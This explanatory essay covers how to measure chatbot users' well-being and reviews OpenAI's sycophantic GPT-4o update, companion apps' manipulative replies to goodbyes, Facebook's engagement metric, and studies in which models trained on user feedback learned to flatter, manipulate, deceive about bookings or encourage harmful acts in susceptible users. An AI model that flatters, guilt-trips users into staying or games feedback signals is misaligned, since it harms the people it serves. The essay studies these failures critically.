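Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to account for people missing from their Character.AI survey. This method models who answers and adjusts the results accordingly. It gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it works best with a variable that affects whether people answer and has no other connection with their well-being. Survey data rarely include one, but a company could create it by offering a random half of each group $20 to answer and the rest $5.

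Even if monotonicity holds, Lee's bounds apply only to the people who would answer under either version, 70 percent of the sample in this example. They exclude the 10 percent who didn't answer because of the update, who might include the people it hurt most. Researchers would learn more about this group by phoning a random sample of nonrespondents than by using any formula.

### How many people a study needs

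Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (*power*) and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none (*significance*). For an effect of d standard deviations, the number of answers needed in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 takes responses from about 1,570 people per group. If 70 percent answer, the company has to assign about 2,240 to each group. Adjusting for people's scores on a baseline questionnaire cuts the required responses to about 800 per group if scores before and after the update correlate at 0.7.

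Harm to a small minority is far harder to detect. Suppose 2 percent of users lose half a standard deviation, which is 10 points on the WHO-5 in the example above, and nobody else changes. The average falls by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of d, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

| Who is in the study | Average effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed per group |
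|---|---|---|
| All users, each of whom loses 0.10 | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| All users, 2 percent of whom lose 0.5 | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| Only the vulnerable 2 percent | 0.50 | 63 |
| A group in which half the people are vulnerable | 0.25 | 251 |

A trial with 1,570 people per group would include only about 31 vulnerable people in each, so the researchers would almost certainly report no effect. If they knew whom to recruit, 126 vulnerable people in total would be enough. Even if only half the people they recruited were vulnerable, they would need about 250 per group instead of 157,000.

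Researchers therefore have to name the vulnerable groups before the update and recruit enough people from each. If they search through 20 unaffected subgroups afterward, they have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. They also have to define the groups by facts recorded before the update, such as having nobody to confide in, a low starting WHO-5 score, or months of nightly conversations with one companion. They can't define a group as "people who were upset by the change," because the control group contains no equivalent people to compare them with.

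### Can software read well-being from the chats?

Classifiers that check conversations for signs of emotion seem to avoid the need for questionnaires. Phang and colleagues built 25 of them by giving a language model a separate question for each sign. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. The other 20 check for details, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, and run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result.

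Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of conversations inside OpenAI. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users and found that people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. In the month-long trial, people who started out lonelier also tended to show more of the signs the classifiers detect. This supports using the classifiers to describe groups. Phang and colleagues claim only that use, and they warn that the classifiers can misjudge individual conversations.

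An update can change the classifiers' results without changing how anyone feels. Six of the 20 detailed classifiers judge the chatbot's messages and two judge exchanges between user and chatbot, so a new model that stops saying "honey" will score lower immediately. An update that only shortened conversations would also appear to reduce distress, because in the trial a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100, it will flag about 10 percent of harmless ten-message conversations and 63 percent of harmless hundred-message ones.

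Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), who are clinicians and researchers, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar things in very different states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and to find out how they slept. Classifiers also can't assess users who have left after an update, because those users provide no text.

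Classifiers may be most useful for recruiting vulnerable people into a trial that still measures welfare by questionnaire. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If only these users lost welfare, by half a standard deviation, the average loss across all users would be 0.00075 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 28 million answers per group to detect it. If a classifier correctly labeled 99 percent of attached users and 99 percent of everyone else, only about 13 percent of the people it flagged would be attached, because attachment is so rare. But the average loss among everyone flagged would be about 0.065 standard deviations, so a trial among them would need only about 3,700 answers per group.

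That accuracy is hypothetical, and even experts find such conversations difficult to judge. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. They were judging the chatbot's replies, which are presumably easier to assess than the state of a person they have never met.

### Well-being benchmarks for models

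Benchmarks test the model before it reaches users. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,229 questions covering seven areas of life, from close relationships to finances, and language models score the answers. The scores are combined with a geometric mean, which penalizes imbalance. A model with 90 in one area and 40 in another would get 60, where an ordinary average would give 65. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes HumaneBench, which tested 15 models on 800 prompts about matters such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Many models did better when told to put well-being first, and most became harmful when told to disregard it.

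MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a larger and more carefully checked test. It tests ten models on 809 kinds of behavior, each in six situations, for a total of 48,540 conversations with simulated users. A language model judges whether each behavior occurred. Experts agreed with its judgments in 80.5 percent of assessments and disagreed in 6.9 percent. In a separate review, the majority view of outside experts matched the model's judgment in 83.3 percent of cases, but agreement among those experts varied widely by behavior.

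ImpactBench could be useful before an update because it tests behavior directly related to retention. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7 percent of the time. If a new version did so much more often, the company could reasonably expect shorter sessions and regard some of the drop as harmless. Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests after every major update for this kind of comparison.

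But benchmarks of this kind, like the scores that compared GPT-4o's empathy with its successors', measure a model's replies and don't track real people. MIT Media Lab states that its scores don't directly measure effects on users, and that passing a test of support for people's autonomy doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. Simulated users also have no relationships or sleep for a chat to affect. The randomized release could eventually show which benchmark scores predict changes in real users' well-being, and any that do would save later studies a lot of work.

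### Contacting people who have left

Phang and colleagues think users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it. Opting in makes the sample less typical, because people who agree to a study may be less private or less distressed than those who refuse. Randomizing people after they agree keeps the comparison between versions fair, but the result may not apply to everyone else.

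Researchers should ask users before the release for permission to contact them later. Someone who has deleted a companion app may not want to be reminded of it, and an email that mentions the companion could reveal the relationship to a spouse who shares the inbox. The invitation should therefore explain that the researchers will write again even if users leave the app, let users choose how they are contacted, and allow them to withdraw at any time. Messages should have a neutral subject line and must not invite users back to the app, because winning them back would undo the departures the study is trying to understand.

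People recruited because of their chats also need to know why they were chosen. Someone who agreed to "a study of app users" might be upset to learn that the company invited her because its software had labeled her emotionally attached. Recruiting by questionnaire avoids scanning conversations, but misses people who won't admit to being attached.

A university or another independent body could hold the names and answers and give the company only group results. Morrin and colleagues propose similar precautions for a more ambitious project, in which patients would donate transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. They recommend collecting as little as possible, keeping names apart from the data, and allowing access only through secure research systems. Health records could reveal hospital admissions and self-harm that an emailed questionnaire would miss, but they are far more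 sensitive. Whatever the study collects, someone qualified must be ready to respond when a participant writes that she is in danger.

Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that following people over time is too noisy and too intrusive. They agree that it is difficult, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This reply is persuasive for a small, voluntary study, but it would not justify monitoring every user's mood indefinitely.

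### Reading the signals together

In the table, "lower" and "higher" are relative to the group that kept the old version, so ordinary departures and seasonal changes don't count toward the result. Each interpretation also depends on the two groups having similar response rates.

| Use | Well-being | Other signals | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Same or higher after six months | Many leavers had tried to cut down, and few accept the old version | Healthy disengagement |
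| Lower | Lower after six months | Leavers have found no other help, and a random offer of the old version brings a lasting gain | Degraded support |
| Lower | Lower at two weeks, same or higher after six months | Daily distress peaks early and fades | Passing grief or withdrawal |
| Lower | Same on average, lower in a group named in advance | That group had few people to confide in | Harm to a minority that the average hides |
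| Same | Lower | Users say they have nowhere else to go | Harm to people who stay |
| Higher | Same or lower | People use the chatbot more than they say they want to | A more compelling product that helps no more than before |
| Lower | Same among those who answer | Far fewer people answer in the new-version group | No conclusion until researchers reach more of the missing people |
| Lower | Not measured | Angry posts, or fewer signs of distress in the chats | Neither healthy disengagement nor harm |

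## What happened when companies steered by return visits?

Companies already release updates to random groups of users, but what they learn depends on which outcome they compare. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

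### Does return show usefulness?

OpenAI argues that its goals align with its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will keep subscribing. A flat monthly fee gives this argument some support, since a subscriber who asks two questions a week pays as much as one who chats for hours every day, and costs less to serve. But OpenAI still loses the fee when someone cancels after finishing a degree or getting over a divorce.

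People return to products that are useful, but they also return out of habit or because they are flattered. Suppose half of a chatbot's users got real help last week, and 60 percent of them return this week. If only 20 percent of the others return, a returning user has a 75 percent chance of having been helped. If an update then makes the chatbot so flattering that 50 percent of the others return, that chance falls to about 55 percent. A company that used return visits to measure usefulness would count the update as a large success because overall return rose from 40 to 55 percent, even though the update helped nobody.

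OpenAI's two criteria can also conflict. One of its examples is a person who wants to understand lab results. If ChatGPT explains them well on Monday, she may have no reason to open it on Tuesday, whereas a muddled explanation might bring her back twice. The worse answer would then score higher on daily return. Monthly return is less prone to this error because she will probably need help with something else within a month, but it takes longer to measure.

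### The update that won its tests

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* appeared three months after OpenAI was misled partly by its data on daily return. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that tracking how often people used it had been controversial inside the company in early 2023. By April 2025, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure.

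That month, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many candidate versions, chose a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

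OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update became so flattering. In reinforcement learning, engineers have a model write responses, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model to produce more responses like those that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new signal rewarded what users liked, and the sycophancy experiments described earlier show that people tend to like a chatbot that takes their side.

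Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and objected. One member told the reporters that it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, although some testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI put good figures from its users ahead of its expert testers' misgivings.

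| Check before release | What OpenAI examined | Why it didn't stop HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results looked good, and no test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | OpenAI gave the testers' doubts less weight than the figures |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Sycophancy wasn't a formal ground for blocking a release |
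| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test by then, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The A/B test probably measured the effect on return visits correctly. If OpenAI assigned users at random, as is usual, then HH itself made people more likely to come back. The problem was the choice of outcomes. Thumbs ratings, preferences and return visits can all rise when a chatbot flatters people, so agreement among them was much weaker evidence of benefit than agreement among three separate measures of benefit would have been.

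OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once about unearned praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In this case, the people who complained publicly had noticed a fault that the company's measurements missed, though they were no more typical of ChatGPT's users than the people who later protested at losing GPT-4o.

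In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues partly tired of warmth. It wouldn't help with users who keep enjoying a chatbot that encourages their delusions. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so we can't tell how long its appeal would have lasted.

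The episode also doesn't show how much harm HH did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases are alarming, but they didn't all involve HH, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the crises the chatbot caused. The rollback didn't remove the problem either. After public anger over HH's obvious flattery, OpenAI returned to GG, a milder version from late March whose gains in math, science and coding the company wanted to keep. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

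OpenAI treated evidence about heavy use more cautiously. Its month-long trial with MIT, published in March 2025, found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. Their doubts had some basis, because the result was a correlation. But a reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so it needs less evidence than a change to the model's personality. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August.

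### After ChatGPT became less agreeable

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o that month, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users found the new model cold. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

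In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figure for any fall in usage, so their report doesn't establish that making ChatGPT safer drove people away. If usage did fall, the cause could also have been that rivals had improved, or that OpenAI had angered many people by taking away their choice of model.

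A company can meet such a target in different ways. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot an average of 3.5 days a week, which makes 500 daily users. To reach 525, the company could attract 50 more people with the same habits or get each existing user to open the app one extra day about every six weeks. The daily total would be the same whether the extra day came from a new feature that saves time or from a chatbot that is harder to leave alone.

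OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company is building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals", and that return visits show it is useful enough to come back to. Return visits may well accompany usefulness in most updates. But the HH update had better daily return, and OpenAI still concluded that releasing it had been "the wrong call". The company therefore can't infer usefulness from return visits when its testers disagree with its figures.

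Pressure to grow continued. Newsday reported that in December 2025 Altman issued a "code red" memo calling for better speed, reliability and personalization. Better speed and reliability should bring people back mainly by making ChatGPT more useful, while personalization could do so by helping them or by deepening their attachment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber attrition remained a challenge.

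### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A chatbot can also try to stop people from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to software. In three sets of conversations, between 12 and 23 percent included a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so a company that intervened at the farewell would most often reach its heaviest users.

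They then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the app's reply by hand. PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 percent of farewells, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent, an average of 37.4 percent across the five. Flourish, the well-being app whose student trial was mentioned earlier, gave none.

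De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and let people stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results of both experiments. Asterisks mark intentions to quit that were significantly higher than after a neutral reply.

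| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74* |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60* |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
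| Claims that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70* |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics tested made people stay longer and write more, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity kept people talking after a hint such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "You can't stop me", a message that would count in the chatbot's favor in an engagement log.

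Needy or controlling replies can therefore raise both engagement and attrition, because people spend more time in the app at first and quit later. Suppose 1,000 people each use an app for ten minutes a day and 2 percent of them quit each week. An update makes the chatbot describe holding people back whenever they say goodbye. If every session ends this way, each lasts 47 seconds longer, based on the experiment. Suppose the weekly quitting rate also rises to 3 percent.

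| Time since the update | Users, old version | Users, new version | Total daily minutes, old version | Total daily minutes, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 960 | 941 | 9,600 | 10,150 |
| 8 weeks | 851 | 784 | 8,510 | 8,450 |
| 26 weeks | 591 | 453 | 5,910 | 4,880 |

A two-week test would show nearly 6 percent more use. Total use falls behind only in the eighth week. The average time per remaining user stays 8 percent higher however many people leave, so a company that reported only this average would never see the damage.

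A company that tracked retention would eventually notice that tactic, but it might not notice the most effective one. Hinting at something the user would miss kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral reply and didn't measurably increase their intention to quit. A company that dropped the tactics that drove users away would drop the clinging and the threats but could keep the hints. The comparison may make the hints look slightly better than they are, because the neutral reply in the second experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could also have put some people off.

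These experiments didn't measure welfare or whether people actually quit. Another minute or so of chat is a small burden, and participants had only just started using the chatbot, so guilt might work better on someone who has confided in a companion app for a year. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether companies designed the replies or trained models in ways that happened to produce them, or whether the companies even knew about them. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay, but one app isn't enough to show that its focus on well-being is the reason.

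### What companies publish and what laws require

OpenAI has published its safety team's estimate that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The 0.15 percent with possible signs of emotional attachment, mentioned earlier, is about 1.2 million. These figures count warning signs and don't show what happened to anyone afterward.

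Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI has also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Usage figures alone can't show how those teenagers are doing. Like the benchmarks described earlier, a sycophancy test such as Anthropic's measures only a model's replies.

Publishing a measure also doesn't mean it affects decisions. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. This commitment matters more than a published percentage because OpenAI said what it would do about a bad result. But its two post-mortems give no score at which a launch would stop. Better evidence would be a threshold set before testing and a record of a popular version that OpenAI held back for failing to meet it. GPT-5's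 release is indirect evidence that OpenAI was willing to make ChatGPT less flattering, but the memo two months later shows that it still set targets for daily use.

Lawmakers have begun to restrict some tactics that keep users talking. China's rules for companion services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This seems to cover most of the replies in the goodbye study. Providers must also assess safety before launch, after significant technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover usage duration, users' ages, complaints, and how the provider identifies and responds to people in extreme situations,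 but it doesn't have to compare how users fare before and after a change. The maximum fine is about $30,000, and the rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares companion chatbot laws in three US states. Washington's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is the broadest on engagement. It restricts excessive praise of minors, attempts to discourage them from taking breaks, and prompts for them to return for emotional support. Oregon's law, which takes effect the same day, mainly targets rewards that prolong use by minors. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, doesn't regulate such tactics. However, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state's governor signed further bills in September that include limits on chatbot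 sessions.

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states. It groups their provisions under headings such as disclosure, risk assessment, independent audits, testing and limits on engagement tactics. None of the headings is for data on how users fare, although regulators could perhaps interpret a testing or audit requirement to include it. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get future laws to exempt some of their key products.

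SB 243 comes closest to requiring figures about users in distress. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). If a company's referrals rose from 10,000 one year to 15,000 the next, more of its users may have been in danger, but the company may also have gained users, become better at detecting danger, or raised more false alarms. The number doesn't show whether anyone contacted the crisis service or felt better later. If people in distress quit after an update, referrals would fall, and the company might appear safer.

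The law, published in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), allows a company's report to the state to include only the items it lists. A company that tracked its users for six months after an update, including those who left, could publish the results elsewhere but not in that report.

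## Could a welfare metric bring addictive design back?

If a regulator or a company's board asked for figures on how a chatbot's users are doing, the company would want those figures to rise. It could raise them by helping people, but also by changing who answers the questions, when they answer, or what it assumes about people who have left. Some of these shortcuts reward the addictive designs that a welfare metric is supposed to discourage.

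### How a measure fails once it becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A chatbot's satisfaction score could fail in this way. Suppose careful answers can raise the score by up to 10 points, and each point raises the user's welfare by a point. Flattery can raise the score without limit, but each point lowers welfare by a point. A company that wants 10 more points can get them all from better answers. If it wants 20, it has to add 10 points of flattery, which cancels the gain in welfare. If it wants 30, its users end up 10 points worse off than when it started. Raising the score improves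 welfare only until the company can no longer do so with better answers.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a target omits something that matters, optimization can sacrifice a great deal of it for a tiny gain in the score. In the paper's example, a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization doesn't always make results worse. A company therefore has to test a welfare measure under the optimization pressure it will face in use, rather than rely only on a correlation found before anyone was optimizing for the measure.

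### Metrics that reward keeping people

Suppose two designs for a support chatbot each have 100 users, whose welfare we can score from 0 to 10. Design A helps 40 users so much that they leave with a score of 8, and the 60 who remain average 5. Under design B, the same 60 also average 5, but reminders and reproachful goodbyes keep the other 40 from leaving. Those 40 score 7 because the chatbot still takes up their evenings.

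| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 people helped most | Leave, at 8 | Stay, at 7 |
| The other 60 | Stay, at 5 | Stay, at 5 |
| Average among active users | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Average if each departure counts as zero | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Average among everyone who ever used it | 6.2 | 5.8 |

A company that surveyed only active users would choose B, even without cynical motives. The 40 people B has kept are its happiest users and might well write grateful reviews. They don't know that they would be at 8 with the other design.

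Counting every departure as harm leads to the same mistake, even if the rule is a well-meant response to the posts mourning GPT-4o. A wins only if the company gives a score above 7 to each person who left. With any lower figure, the company could raise its welfare score by making the chatbot harder to leave.

Asking about mood at the end of each chat is easy and seems closer to measuring welfare than counting visits. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that people feel relief and comfort immediately and can easily express them in ratings, whereas long-term emotional well-being is much less visible. A woman who has quarreled with her sister may feel better if she is told she was right and worse if she is told to apologize, even if apologizing would help her more by next month.

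Feeling good after a conversation may also give users a reason to return. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that sycophantic AI reliably made people feel understood and validated, feelings they associate more with close relationships, and that dealing with other people came to feel like more effort. Some developers reward mood and engagement together. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for emotional conversations, gives credit for replies that leave a simulated user less upset or "more willing to engage".

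### When every departure counts as healthy

A company that treated all departures as successes would have the opposite incentive. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 users average 7 on the welfare metric, and the other 20 average 3. The 20 write at length in the middle of the night, which is expensive, and some mention self-harm, which worries the company's lawyers. The company caps nightly messages and answers any painful message with a hotline number. The 20 stop using the chatbot, and their average falls to 2.

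| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 | Stay, at 7 | Stay, at 7 |
| The 20 | Stay, at 3 | Leave, at 2 |
| Average among active users | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Average if each departure counts as 8 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Average among everyone who ever used it | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The company can report its best result yet even though it has harmed its neediest users. The harm may be unintended, since an overcautious safety rule could have the same effect. The rising average would discourage anyone from investigating.

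People who rely heavily on a chatbot are often poorly placed to lose it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Software summarized groups of conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, and in about a quarter of the summaries, users' other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* reports that some teenagers left Character.AI because of new restrictions. A company that counted departures as healthy would include these.

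No fixed score for departures works in both examples. The company must score each person who leaves above 7 to prefer Design A, but below 3 to avoid rewarding the cut in support. So it has to find out how the people who left are doing.

Even the average among everyone who ever used the product can rise without anyone being better off. If the company in the second example recruited 100 cheerful people already at 8, that average would rise from 6.0 to 7.0. The randomized release described earlier prevents this by fixing in advance who is in the comparison.

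### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has already tried to steer a product using a proxy for well-being. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had suggested was bad for people's mental health. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that the company also acted out of fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook, after comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

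The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave a post one point for a like and five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text. Angry reactions also earned five points, as The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* explains. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to an internal note that CNN reported, Facebook put the first version together in just over a month.

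Leaving the multipliers aside, a baby photo with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points. An insulting post about a politician with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 significant comments would earn 1,010. The formula rewarded arguments with strangers as well as conversations with friends, although the research behind the change gave no reason to think arguments were good for anyone.

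Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. In tests that August, the change also slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook daily. According to one internal memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Researchers found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshared posts. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. According to the Post's story, excerpted in Machine Learning Times, company data scientists in 2019 linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news.

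Facebook replied that a ranking change hadn't caused the world's divisions, many of which were older than the platform. Lars Backstrom, a vice president, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was based on a "significant amount" of research, that Facebook had tested several versions, and that earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares.

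Part of this defense is sound. Nieman Lab described a report that found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change. But Nieman Lab acknowledged that such content might have risen anyway. The documents are also better evidence about angry posts than about users' welfare. But within months of the change, Facebook's own surveys had shown that many users disliked the result, while daily use suggested success. One employee had said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." OpenAI makes much the same argument when it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness.

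### Training a chatbot on users' reactions

Publishers and political parties on Facebook had to work out what the formula rewarded, but when a company trains a chatbot on users' reactions, the training process does this automatically. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and some gave it better ratings if it encouraged them.

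The model learned to give that encouragement. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to recognize them from what they wrote and treated almost everyone else properly. A metric based on average ratings would have improved. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to prevent the behavior. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but when lying about failed bookings no longer worked, a booking assistant learned to talk customers out of booking.

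These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to be easy to exploit. Meta tested a milder version on real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant partly to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users gave to about one message in 1,000. They chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

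| Weight given to "Love" reactions | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the most heavily trained version started saying goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation.

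Rewarding mood directly has also produced flattery. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Tencent, used a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation as the reward. A small model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, though the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training. About a quarter of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

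Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied the share of validation-seekers in training from zero to half and tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Before training, when Reddit users had judged a poster at fault, the model still said the poster wasn't in the wrong about 34 percent of the time. That rate hardly changed after training with no validation-seekers, but rose by three or four points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers included. The trained models could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but they endorsed everyone more readily.

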